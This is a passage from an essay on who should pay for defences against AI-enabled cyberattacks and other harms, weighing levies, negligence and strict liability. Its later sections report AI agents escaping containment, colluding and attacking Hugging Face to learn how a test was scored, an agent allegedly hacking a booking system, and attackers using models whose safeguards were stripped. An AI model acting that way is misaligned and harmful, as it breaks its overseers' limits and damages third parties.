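| Each hospital adds its own protection | 3 | 3 | 6 |
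| An AI firm blocks more suspicious requests | 2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The software company is the cheapest cost avoider. If it has to pay for the losses, it will spend $1 million on fixing the flaw to avoid $8 million of them. If the AI firm has to pay instead, its own precaution would cost $2 million and save only $1.5 million, because attackers would switch to other tools. The AI firm would do better to pay the $10 million in losses and leave the flaw unfixed. It could also pay the software company to fix the code, and Glasswing is partly an arrangement of that kind, but no AI firm can make such a deal with everyone who has written insecure code.

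This is a good argument about who should do the repair, but a weaker one about who should ultimately pay for it. Say that before AI, attackers rarely found flaws like this one, and the hospitals' expected losses were only $500,000 a year. The software company was then right not to spend $1 million on preventing them. AI raised the losses twentyfold, which made that reasonable decision expensive. The company should still secure the code, since nobody else can do it so cheaply, but it can fairly object to paying for the work. Its objection would be much weaker if it had known about the flaw for years and could have fixed it for $10,000.

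Owners of running systems can also be careless. Computer Weekly reports that companies are most at risk because they fail to update their systems or use basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A large retailer that skips these measures can hardly expect an AI firm to pay the whole cost of a break-in.

### Owners who cannot pay

Profitable software companies and large retailers can pay for their own security, but volunteer maintainers can't. If the $1 million repair in the example fell to an unpaid volunteer, he would probably take the program offline, which would hurt everyone who relies on it. It makes more sense to charge the companies that sell products built on his code. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 takes roughly this approach. It makes companies that sell digital products responsible for the security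 of those products, including the open-source components inside them, and largely exempts volunteers who don't sell their code.

Small hospitals have a similar problem. Each hospital in the example would have to spend $30,000 a year on protection, money that might otherwise pay part of a nurse's salary, and would need someone who knew what to buy. OpenAI acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run advanced security models themselves, and plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. Even if the patch is free, an operator without security staff isn't a cheap cost avoider in practice.

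Some of these operators will need help from taxpayers or AI firms, but paying for their security can reward neglect. Suppose two water utilities own the same ageing control system, and one spends $2 million replacing it. If the government later pays for the other's replacement, the careful utility's customers have paid twice, once through their water bills and again through their taxes. Limiting the help to operators too poor to upgrade would reduce this unfairness, though somebody would have to check their accounts.

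### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask governments to fund

Anthropic's June framework has two parts. The first sets out duties for large developers, such as testing their models, reporting incidents and protecting their systems from theft, and developers would presumably pay for these. The second lists programmes to make society more resilient. Anthropic wants many of these programmes funded but does not propose a levy on developers or any other source of money.

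The list is long, and some of it would be expensive:

- Money for the national cybersecurity agency and similar bodies to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as now, and to deal with each in under seven days.
- Engineers to work inside water utilities, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electricity cooperatives.
- A reserve of control equipment for power grids and water systems, because replacements take a long time to arrive, and a programme to replace outdated systems.
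- Stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, more research on broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can switch quickly to new vaccines.

Anthropic proposes binding duties for other industries. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders, and operators of critical infrastructure would have to install patches on a fixed schedule. It also says that resilience needs governments, industry and civil society to work together, which allows for contributions from AI firms but doesn't commit them to any.

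Some of the public money might go to AI firms. Anthropic calls for public funding of partnerships between AI developers and biodefence researchers, and of AI tools that write and test patches. These could be good uses of the money, but a developer with products to sell has an interest in recommending them.

Anthropic suggests pooling the industry's money only for independent evaluation, where it proposes government funding or "a common industry fund" so that the outside experts who assess a developer's models don't depend on that developer for their income. It can consistently want a fund for evaluators and none for water utilities, because an evaluator may go easy on a developer that pays him, while a water utility's engineer has no such conflict of interest. But having suggested one shared fund, Anthropic can't easily argue that developers could never divide a bill among themselves. Still,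 splitting a few million dollars for evaluators would cause fewer quarrels than splitting billions for defence.

OpenAI takes a similar position on resilience. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), also from June, asks policymakers to invest in biodefence, cybersecurity and infrastructure protection wherever the threats come from, and again names no levy. It differs from Anthropic on evaluation, proposing that large developers hire their own auditors and that the government pay for its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI offers models and expertise, while governments would fund testing facilities and support manufacturing.

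OpenAI has said more about taxes. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April, proposes shifting taxes towards capital and "AI-driven gains", so that governments can still pay for public programmes if wages become a smaller share of the economy. It also suggests a national investment fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth. OpenAI doesn't connect either idea to defence costs, but a government could spend the extra tax revenue on defences such as hospital security.

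OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August supported by more than 150 organisations, goes furthest. It asks every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and governments to fund essential services that can't afford to act. It also says frontier firms should provide "significant funding", especially for critical infrastructure with few resources, but doesn't specify how much or how to divide it.

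OpenAI followed the letter with its own pledge. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, along with training and technical support. OpenAI aims to see this used within six months. Those eligible include water companies, grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. This is a lot of help, but like Anthropic's credits it is mostly not cash, so a utility couldn't use it to replace an old pump controller. OpenAI also decides how much to give and to whom, and can stop at any time.

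### What governments are doing

The British government has put some public money into cyber defence while expecting larger companies to protect themselves. Computer Weekly reported that in April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced £90 million over three years, including support for small and medium-sized businesses. The UK has more than five million such businesses, so an even split would give each less than £18. The money can therefore pay for advice and shared services, or for serious help to a small minority of firms, but not for much security at each one.

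The government invited larger companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, and ministers wrote to the heads of more than 180 leading businesses to encourage them to join. Signatories publicly promise to make security a board responsibility, and the government urges them to meet its basic Cyber Essentials standards. Jarvis also described plans for a "national cyber shield", AI that would find and repair flaws at machine speed, and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer. He called on AI companies to help build these defences, but the announcement included no charge on them.

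The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Georgetown University researchers Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the federal government cut the resources of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and gave some of its powers to other bodies, though they give no figures. They argue that AI companies have filled the gap with schemes such as Glasswing, taking on work that the government should lead.

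The cuts complicate the firms' own plans. In April, OpenAI named CISA-supported programmes as one way to reach small hospitals. CISA would also presumably have to grow a great deal to handle even ten times as many vulnerability reports, the low end of Anthropic's range. Farber's objection applies because public funding is a poor alternative to a levy while the government is cutting that funding.

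Ji and Lohn make a good case for public leadership. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but the harder job is installing those patches on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run all the time. The companies also have some incentive to limit their liability and bad publicity, but that is narrower than an incentive to protect the whole country. Ji and Lohn still think AI companies share responsibility for defence because their technology creates some of the threats. A government could lead the work and charge AI firms for part of it.

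### Public costs and private gains

The most common complaint about public funding is that AI firms would keep their profits while everyone else paid for the damage. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, makes this complaint about the paper behind OpenAI's 20 ideas. He argues that OpenAI accepts responsibility for testing a model before release but leaves the public to deal with later risks. For example, he objects to its request that governments develop tools to protect models and prevent misuse. He also notes that OpenAI promised its former safety team 20 per cent of its computing power, and says it delivered 1 or 2 per cent.

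The point about tools is convincing, at least for tools that protect a company's own product. Preventing misuse of ChatGPT is part of the cost of selling it, just as brakes are part of the cost of making a car. A city's pathogen detectors are different because people would want them even if OpenAI had never existed. The broken promise to the safety team is a reason not to rely on voluntary pledges, but it doesn't show whether a levy would be fairer than a tax.

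Defenders of public funding can reply that ordinary taxes already take a share of private gains. If AI firms become as profitable as their investors hope, they will pay a lot of tax, and OpenAI's proposals would increase that amount. Firms that lose money usually owe little tax on profits, but a government can borrow for defence now and repay the debt when the firms become profitable.

This reply only partly succeeds. Suppose a defence programme costs $1 billion, $400 million of that is due to AI, and AI firms pay 2 per cent of all taxes. They would pay $8 million of the $400 million, and other taxpayers would cover the remaining $392 million. Those taxpayers may get cheaper services and better medicine from AI in return, but a retired teacher who never uses a chatbot would still help pay for its side effects. The complaint doesn't apply to the other $600 million, which the country would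 have had to spend without AI.

Public funding also doesn't have to free firms from liability for losses they can be shown to have caused. OpenAI says the law should keep developers accountable for severe harms and give them no blanket protection from liability. Anthropic says that obeying a new federal safety law shouldn't by itself protect a developer from claims under state law. A hospital could then use a publicly funded patch and still sue the developer whose AI agent broke into its network. If an anonymous criminal broke in instead, using a model nobody could identify, the hospital would have no one to sue, and taxpayers would cover whatever help it received.

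## Whether firms must have done wrong, or known the risk, to owe money

A frontier firm asked to pay for defence might reply that it broke no law and couldn't have foreseen the attacks. If that excuse is valid, much of the polluter-pays case fails, and victims and taxpayers bear the cost. Climate ethicists have argued about the same excuse for years, because people burned coal for generations before scientists agreed that it was dangerously warming the planet.

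### Excusable ignorance in the climate debate

A contributor is excusably ignorant if it could not reasonably have known that its activity was harmful. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, quotes the philosopher Derek Bell's view that such a contributor shouldn't be liable for the resulting costs. How many emissions this excuses depends on when people should have known that emissions were harmful. Butt lists 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995 as dates from the debate. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published a paper on how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, and in 1990 the UN's climate panel published its first report.

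Most philosophers who accept the excuse use 1990 as the cut-off. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, calculates that 48.6 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 came before that year. Moving the cut-off to 1995 raises the figure to 55.6 per cent.

García-Portela (2020), in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, points out that a single date is also misleading, because awareness grew gradually. Guy Callendar published data linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures in 1938, and President Lyndon Johnson warned Congress about it in 1965. She thinks emitters before 1990 may have had good reasons to carry on but also had reasons to worry, so others can fairly ask them to justify what they did. Her argument supports symbolic reparation for losses that money doesn't capture, such as a community's loss of self-respect. She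 doesn't conclude that these emitters owe full compensation.

Caney considers several reasons why emitters who didn't know their emissions were harmful might still owe money. One is that they had some warning that emissions might be harmful and should have been cautious. He thinks it is wrong to charge people who had only a warning as much as people who knew, but sees no obvious way to decide how much less they should pay.

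Another reason to make emitters pay even if they didn't know the risk is that they would have carried on anyway. Emissions kept rising after everybody knew about climate change, so earlier knowledge would probably have made little difference. Caney rejects this argument because it treats people as guilty of a wrong they never had the chance to avoid. Butt defends it by separating blame from the duty to put something right, which philosophers call remedial responsibility. He argues that if we are convinced the emitters would have done the same with full knowledge, their ignorance doesn't remove their duty to repair the damage. He suggests a standard of proof like that of a criminal trial. Butt seems right about repair, but few AI firms will leave evidence that strong of what they would have done if they had known the risk.

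Caney's own solution is a limited form of strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault. He imagines somebody who harms people on the other side of the world by treading on a particular spot. It would be unfair to charge him for harm he could not have expected, but he has less to complain about if he gained from treading there, so Caney would charge him up to the amount he gained. If the harm was $10 million and the gain $2 million, he would owe $2 million, and somebody else would have to pay the other $8 million.

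### What frontier firms knew

Ignorance excuses much less in AI, because the warnings came early and often from the firms themselves. In September 2023 AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with developing weapons. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, cites this promise and several warnings from 2026:

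- In February Anthropic's risk report said that very complex training tasks might, in the longer term, directly reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic added that it wasn't using the kinds of task most likely to do so.
- On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking skills.
- On 13 April Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that Chinese open models would follow within a year and a half.
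- On 19 May METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI companies had seen their models get around constraints and take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks.

These statements rule out excusable ignorance about the general kinds of harm. They also matter in court, where a firm can escape liability for harm caused by someone else's crime if it could not have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that firms' own acknowledgements of misuse make this defence harder, though they expect courts in different states to disagree about it.

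A general warning still isn't knowledge of a particular attack. Ramakrishnan points out that the maker of a narrow system, such as one that drives a car, has a limited range of accidents to foresee, whereas people can misuse a general-purpose model in any number of ways. This matters more for a lawsuit than for a levy. A hospital that sues over one break-in may have to show that the firm could have foreseen something like it. For a levy on the whole industry, it should be enough that the firms expected break-ins to become easier, even if they didn't know which hospitals would suffer.

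Whether a developer knew the risk affects how much of the loss it can fairly refuse to pay, though the loss is the same size either way. Suppose a model adds $50 million to defence costs and earns its developer $20 million. On Caney's view, the developer would owe the full $50 million if it knew the risk, but only $20 million if it had no way of knowing. A developer that knew could also have raised its prices, bought insurance or delayed the release.

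But it would be perverse to treat a published warning as an admission of wrongdoing. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do because it had tested the model, and it then chose not to release it to the public. A firm that ran no tests would know less, but its ignorance would be hard to excuse.

### Whether releasing a useful model can be wrong

A firm can obey the law and still be reckless, particularly while there are so few laws about frontier models. If it lobbied against a rule that would have prohibited its conduct, the lack of that rule is a weak excuse.

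American courts can already treat the decision to sell something as careless in itself. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks the same would apply to an AI model that its developer could not make safe. Weil doubts that negligence law reaches this far, which is one reason he prefers strict liability.

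Few models are that bad, and most harmful uses come from abilities that are valuable to almost everyone else. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be odd to say that the developer should never have released that model. He adds that publishing a model with strong hacking skills might even be right once many similar models exist, if it helps defenders more than attackers.

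But people can act rightly and still owe money. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's well-known example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. She did nothing wrong, since she would otherwise have frozen, but most people think she should pay for the furniture. The case for charging an AI firm is stronger in that the firm chose its business for profit, not to survive. It is weaker in that a hospital that pays more for security may also save money by using AI, whereas the cabin's owner gets nothing from the hiker's fire. The earlier formula partly accounts for this difference by counting such savings in the added cost.

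### When a firm's own agents break in

The excuses above are weakest when nobody misused the model. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

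Hugging Face presumably bore the first costs, since it had to respond before OpenAI had identified the source. Axios reported in August that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. The request may lead to legal action, but it doesn't compensate anyone, and Axios mentioned no payment to Hugging Face.

This is about as clear a case for the polluter-pays principle as AI is likely to provide. OpenAI built the agents, ran them for its own purposes and was supposed to contain them. No criminal customer shares the blame, and Hugging Face, the victim, has staff who can add up what its response cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already described the general danger in 2024, using an imaginary test in which researchers get a model to write a computer worm that escapes the developer's containment and damages computers around the world.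 They thought the developer might well be liable. On any plausible reading of the principle, OpenAI owes Hugging Face what the attack cost it, apart from any loss that Hugging Face could easily have prevented.

Responsibility is less clear in a smaller incident in Australia. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The man set the goal but apparently didn't ask for a hack. One company may have trained the model and another built the agent. Axios lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent and the user as parties who might share responsibility in such cases.

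Incidents like these account for only part of the cost of defence against AI. If OpenAI repaid Hugging Face in full, the money would not buy a pathogen detector. Stenberg would still have to read his security reports, and hospitals would still have to prepare for criminals who use AI. No firm's escaped agent created that work.

### Negligence, strict liability and a charge without blame

Under negligence law, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. Hugging Face, for example, would have to show that better isolation would have stopped the attack. This can be hard to prove from outside, and Calo told Axios that people are still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice in AI. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to adopt a "malfunction" rule. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or similar wrong if a person did it,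 the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Lior similarly told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer that somebody was at fault without studying the car's software.

The rule would help Hugging Face a lot, and more than the rules for defective products would. Those apply only when a company sells or distributes something, and OpenAI was running a test. But negligence law leaves victims uncompensated when a firm took every reasonable precaution and the harm happened anyway.

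Strict liability would cover them. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would extend it to frontier AI. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its bill in July. It would apply to general-purpose models that are capable of catastrophic harm and took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. A developer would owe compensation if its model did at least one of the following, in a single event or over twelve months:

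- killed 100 or more people;
- seriously injured 500 or more;
- caused $1 billion or more of property damage;
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, the victim could collect the full damages from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them.

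The high thresholds exclude ordinary accidents, but they also exclude most of the costs at issue here. The Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't qualify. If a thousand clinics each spent an extra $50,000 on security, that wouldn't qualify either, because it isn't property damage.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability even for dangerous capabilities, partly because developers who pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit may hold back useful models. It is also hard to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is a less clear case. Under existing law, an activity also stops counting as abnormally dangerous once it becomes common, and AI that can hack may soon be common.

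His other objection is that strict liability fails when the harm exceeds the developer's wealth, as in the earlier pandemic example. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three levels of safety. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures, assuming the developer must always pay what it can.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected payout |
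|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive measures are easily the best for society, since they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer can't pay more than $5 billion, so under strict liability it does best with the basic measures.

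Ramakrishnan thinks negligence works better here because a careful developer may owe nothing. His figures only partly support him. If a court accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer could escape liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. If the court insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a risk that costs it $50 million, so a self-interested developer would keep the basic measures and risk liability. Negligence therefore helps only when reasonable care is fairly cheap. A government would have to require more expensive measures in advance, and Ramakrishnan also concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough.

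A levy doesn't require anyone to show that a firm was careless or that its model caused a particular loss. The firm owes money because it belongs to the group the law charges, just as a shipowner owes harbour dues even if the ship never damages the harbour. Charging that group doesn't imply blame, but lawmakers still need a reason for choosing it. For frontier firms, the best reason is that they chose a profitable activity which they expected to impose costs on other people. On Butt's distinction, someone can have a duty to help put something right without being to blame for it.

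Of the three standards, only a levy could therefore pay for Stenberg's extra hours or for a pathogen detector. But it is a poor substitute for the other two in a case like Hugging Face, where the victim has a claim against one firm and the rest of the industry played no part in the harm. Paying the levy shouldn't release OpenAI from that claim. To avoid charging for the same loss twice, the government could exclude losses that firms have already compensated from the levy's total.

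A government could also compensate victims itself, regardless of who was at fault. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such a scheme, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but doubts that it should cover only injuries from AI. A hospital locked out of its files needs help whatever tools the attacker used, which is a good reason to help all such hospitals. The government could still charge AI firms for the share of the cost that AI added.

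### Whether a charge would make firms hide what they know

If knowing about a risk makes a firm owe more, the firm has a reason not to find out. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main dangers of relying on lawsuits. A developer that tests a model thoroughly can use the test records to show that it took care. But a victim's lawyer can use the same records to show that the model was capable of the harm and that the developer knew, which may lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation to avoid testing. The problem is worse in AI because few regulations make firms look for risks, and the public depends heavily on the firms' own researchers to find them.

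Strict liability removes only part of a developer's temptation to avoid creating evidence. The victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but evidence of it can still lead to punitive damages or persuade a jury to award more. Evidence that the model caused the harm becomes more damaging, because under strict liability it is enough to lose the case. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer might publish a model's weights partly because there would then be no record of who used it for what. Under negligence, a jury could hold that decision against the developer.

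A levy can avoid the problem if the amount a firm pays does not depend on what it discovers. At 1 per cent of revenue, a firm with $10 billion in revenue owes $100 million however many warnings it publishes. The drawback is that a reckless firm owes no more than a careful one with the same revenue.

If the levy depends on risk, some of the temptation returns, though usually in a weaker form. A firm with a 5 per cent share of the levy might discover that its model caused $100 million of losses nobody had linked to AI. If it reported this, strict liability could cost it the full $100 million. A levy would cost it $5 million if the report raised the industry's total by the same amount but left each firm's share unchanged. It could cost much more if the report also increased the firm's own share, because investigators now traced more misuse to its model.

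The law could make hiding such a discovery more expensive. Suppose that reporting it would add $20 million to a firm's levy, and that outside inspectors have a one in four chance of finding it anyway. If they find it, the firm has to pay the $20 million plus a penalty. The expected cost of staying silent is then

$$0.25\times(\$20\text{m}+\text{penalty}),$$

which exceeds $20 million only if the penalty is more than $60 million. With better inspectors, who find three in four, a penalty of $7 million would be enough.

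Ramakrishnan suggests something similar for lawsuits, with extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose a harm, or that don't hire independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and give outsiders the power to check that they do. A levy based on risk would need the same arrangement. A penalty for hiding test results has no effect on a firm that never ran the test, so the law would also have to say which tests are compulsory.

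## Whether a few firms can be charged for harms that open and foreign models also cause

A frontier firm could accept that it owes something and still object to paying while others don't. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its GLM models, and it will probably never pay an American hospital's security bill. The strength of this objection depends partly on how soon open-weight models match frontier models and on which models attackers use.

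### How quickly open models catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Open-weight models* how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the parameters. The average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On the index used for the May estimate, Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

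That index measures general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives July results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for hacking in particular. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

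Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm found open models about 5.7 months behind the best models. The best models now double the length of task they can complete in the same period, so open models can handle tasks roughly half as long.

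Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October Epoch AI estimated that it lagged by six to seven months in hacking, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had estimated about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The gap also varies by task. In the table, the first three rows are launch figures from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and the other two are from The Straits Times.

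| Test | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Attack tasks finished in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Attempts that produced a working attack (Anthropic's test) | 12% | 14% (Mythos) |
| Multi-stage attacks completed (Irregular's test) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |

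GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, except in Anthropic's test. Irregular, a security research firm, used different sets of scenarios for the two models it tested, so that row is only a rough comparison.

An attacker doesn't always need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. In a November test by Vals, an evaluation company, an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a report in Wired.

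### Whether small models could already do what Mythos did

If the capability was already widespread in April, Anthropic added little by building Mythos Preview. Fort comes close to claiming this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells a rival system for finding flaws. AISLE isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap open models. All eight models spotted the flaw behind Anthropic's main FreeBSD example, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model worked out most of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

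But isolating the relevant code removes much of the work. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a large program, whereas AISLE's models only had to recognise it in a short passage. A reader commenting on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the test, counted 12 false alarms in 18 tries on code without the flaw. If that count is right, a maintainer who ran these models on a whole program would get a huge number of false alarms.

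The test is also weak evidence of how well models write exploits. Semgrep, a security company, found in the summer that GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed Anthropic's Claude Code at detecting one common type of flaw. But its co-founder Drew Dennison said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at producing working exploits. He added that the software around a model, which chooses the code to examine, affected Semgrep's results more than the choice of model did. Fort similarly argues that the whole system matters.

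So Fort's test is a good reason not to credit Anthropic with everything AI can now do in software security, but it doesn't show that attackers already had an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

### Which models attackers use

Nobody has a reliable count of how many attacks used each AI model. The best evidence comes from Google, which investigates break-ins and can see misuse of its own Gemini models, but Google tends to miss attackers who run a model privately.

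Attackers seem to use whatever models they can get. In February Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used a tool for switching between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Google also found a server running a program that compares web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it with no human involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the program was connected to several frontier models and several local ones. Even a full record of such an attack might not show how to divide the blame among the models' developers.

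According to Transmit Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mention ChatGPT far more than any other model. But mentions don't show how often a model is used in attacks, and open models are clearly in use too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An analyst at GuidePoint Security said users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, though he thought much of the AI-written malware in circulation was poor.

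Open models may also do more harm per use. Mai and Gausen (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, tested how much models helped would-be criminals. Most gave little help, and the two that gave the most were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards.

Frontier firms therefore contribute to the problem but can't be the only contributors. To see how much they might owe, suppose AI adds $1 billion to a country's costs this year. Frontier firms account for $400 million, open and foreign developers for $250 million, and the attackers themselves for $350 million, but the country can charge only the frontier firms. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be very different.

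### Paying only for one's own share

The simplest argument for charging a few firms is that they owe their own share whether or not anyone else pays. If two factories leak equal amounts of solvent into a river and one is across the border, the local factory still owes half the cost of the clean-up. This is the polluter-pays principle on the group reading, and it supports charging the firms $400 million of the $1 billion.

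The argument is a fairly good answer to the complaint about Z.ai. The frontier firms can't say that they are paying for Z.ai, because its contribution to the harm is in the other $600 million. They can complain that Z.ai isn't paying for its share, but the hospital can make the same complaint.

Misuse of open models is harder to trace, which can make the frontier firms' share of attacks look larger than it is. Suppose investigators trace 300 attacks to hosted frontier models and 100 to open models, which puts the frontier firms' apparent share at 75 per cent. If investigators trace half of the attacks that use hosted models but only a tenth of those that use open ones, the true totals are 600 and 1,000, and the frontier firms' share is 37.5 per cent. A charge based only on traced attacks would make these firms pay twice what they owe. A fair charge therefore needs an allowance for untraced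 attacks, even though somebody has to estimate their number.

### Reaching the capability first

Another argument is that the frontier firms should also pay part of the $250 million, because they reached the capability first and others followed them. On this view, some of the harm done with open models is a delayed effect of the frontier firms' work. This is also a polluter-pays argument, but a firm's contribution to the harm now includes diffusion.

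Some evidence suggests that frontier work changed the timing. Epoch AI found that in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. In May, they reported 262 per cent more than that baseline. No open model was nearly as good then, so open models are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Much of it probably came from defenders finding flaws in their own software, which creates work but isn't an attack.

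Showing that Z.ai followed Anthropic is harder. A developer can learn from published research, or just from knowing that something is possible. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign developers of doing this secretly and without permission. The memo said the resulting models didn't match the originals, but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that, citing the hacking skills of an earlier GLM model. If distilled models can overtake their source, their developers must be adding something of their own.

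Distillation without permission is also an awkward basis for charging the firm whose model was copied. A chemist who publishes a recipe for an explosive bears some responsibility for how readers use it. She bears much less if a burglar copies it from her safe, unless she left the safe open. Similarly, a frontier firm may owe something if it ignored obvious signs of copying, but the copier owes more.

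Being first only makes a capability arrive sooner, so the extra charge is temporary. Suppose that following the frontier firms allowed open developers to reach the capability six months earlier than they would have alone. In the first year that open models have it, half of the $250 million results from the head start. The frontier firms would then owe up to $125 million more, depending on how much responsibility the open developers bear for that harm. From the second year on, they would owe nothing extra.

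(A frontier firm might say the same about its own share, since a rival would soon have built the model if it hadn't. That doesn't work as an excuse. A getaway driver can't avoid punishment by showing that the gang had another driver available.)

The first firm can also use its lead to reduce the harm by giving defenders early access. According to a post about a new paper, reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison with Chinese technology firms would have predicted. The gain was about 40 per cent when the comparison was with large firms from elsewhere. A firm that publishes its model on the first day gives defenders no such head start, so it has a weaker claim to a reduced charge.

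### Taking up the slack

In a normal year, $600 million is still unpaid after the frontier firms have paid their $400 million. The most ambitious argument is that these firms should cover this too. The unpaid amount resembles what Caney called the Remainder, except that some of those who owe it could pay but refuse. Philosophers call covering their share for them "taking up the slack".

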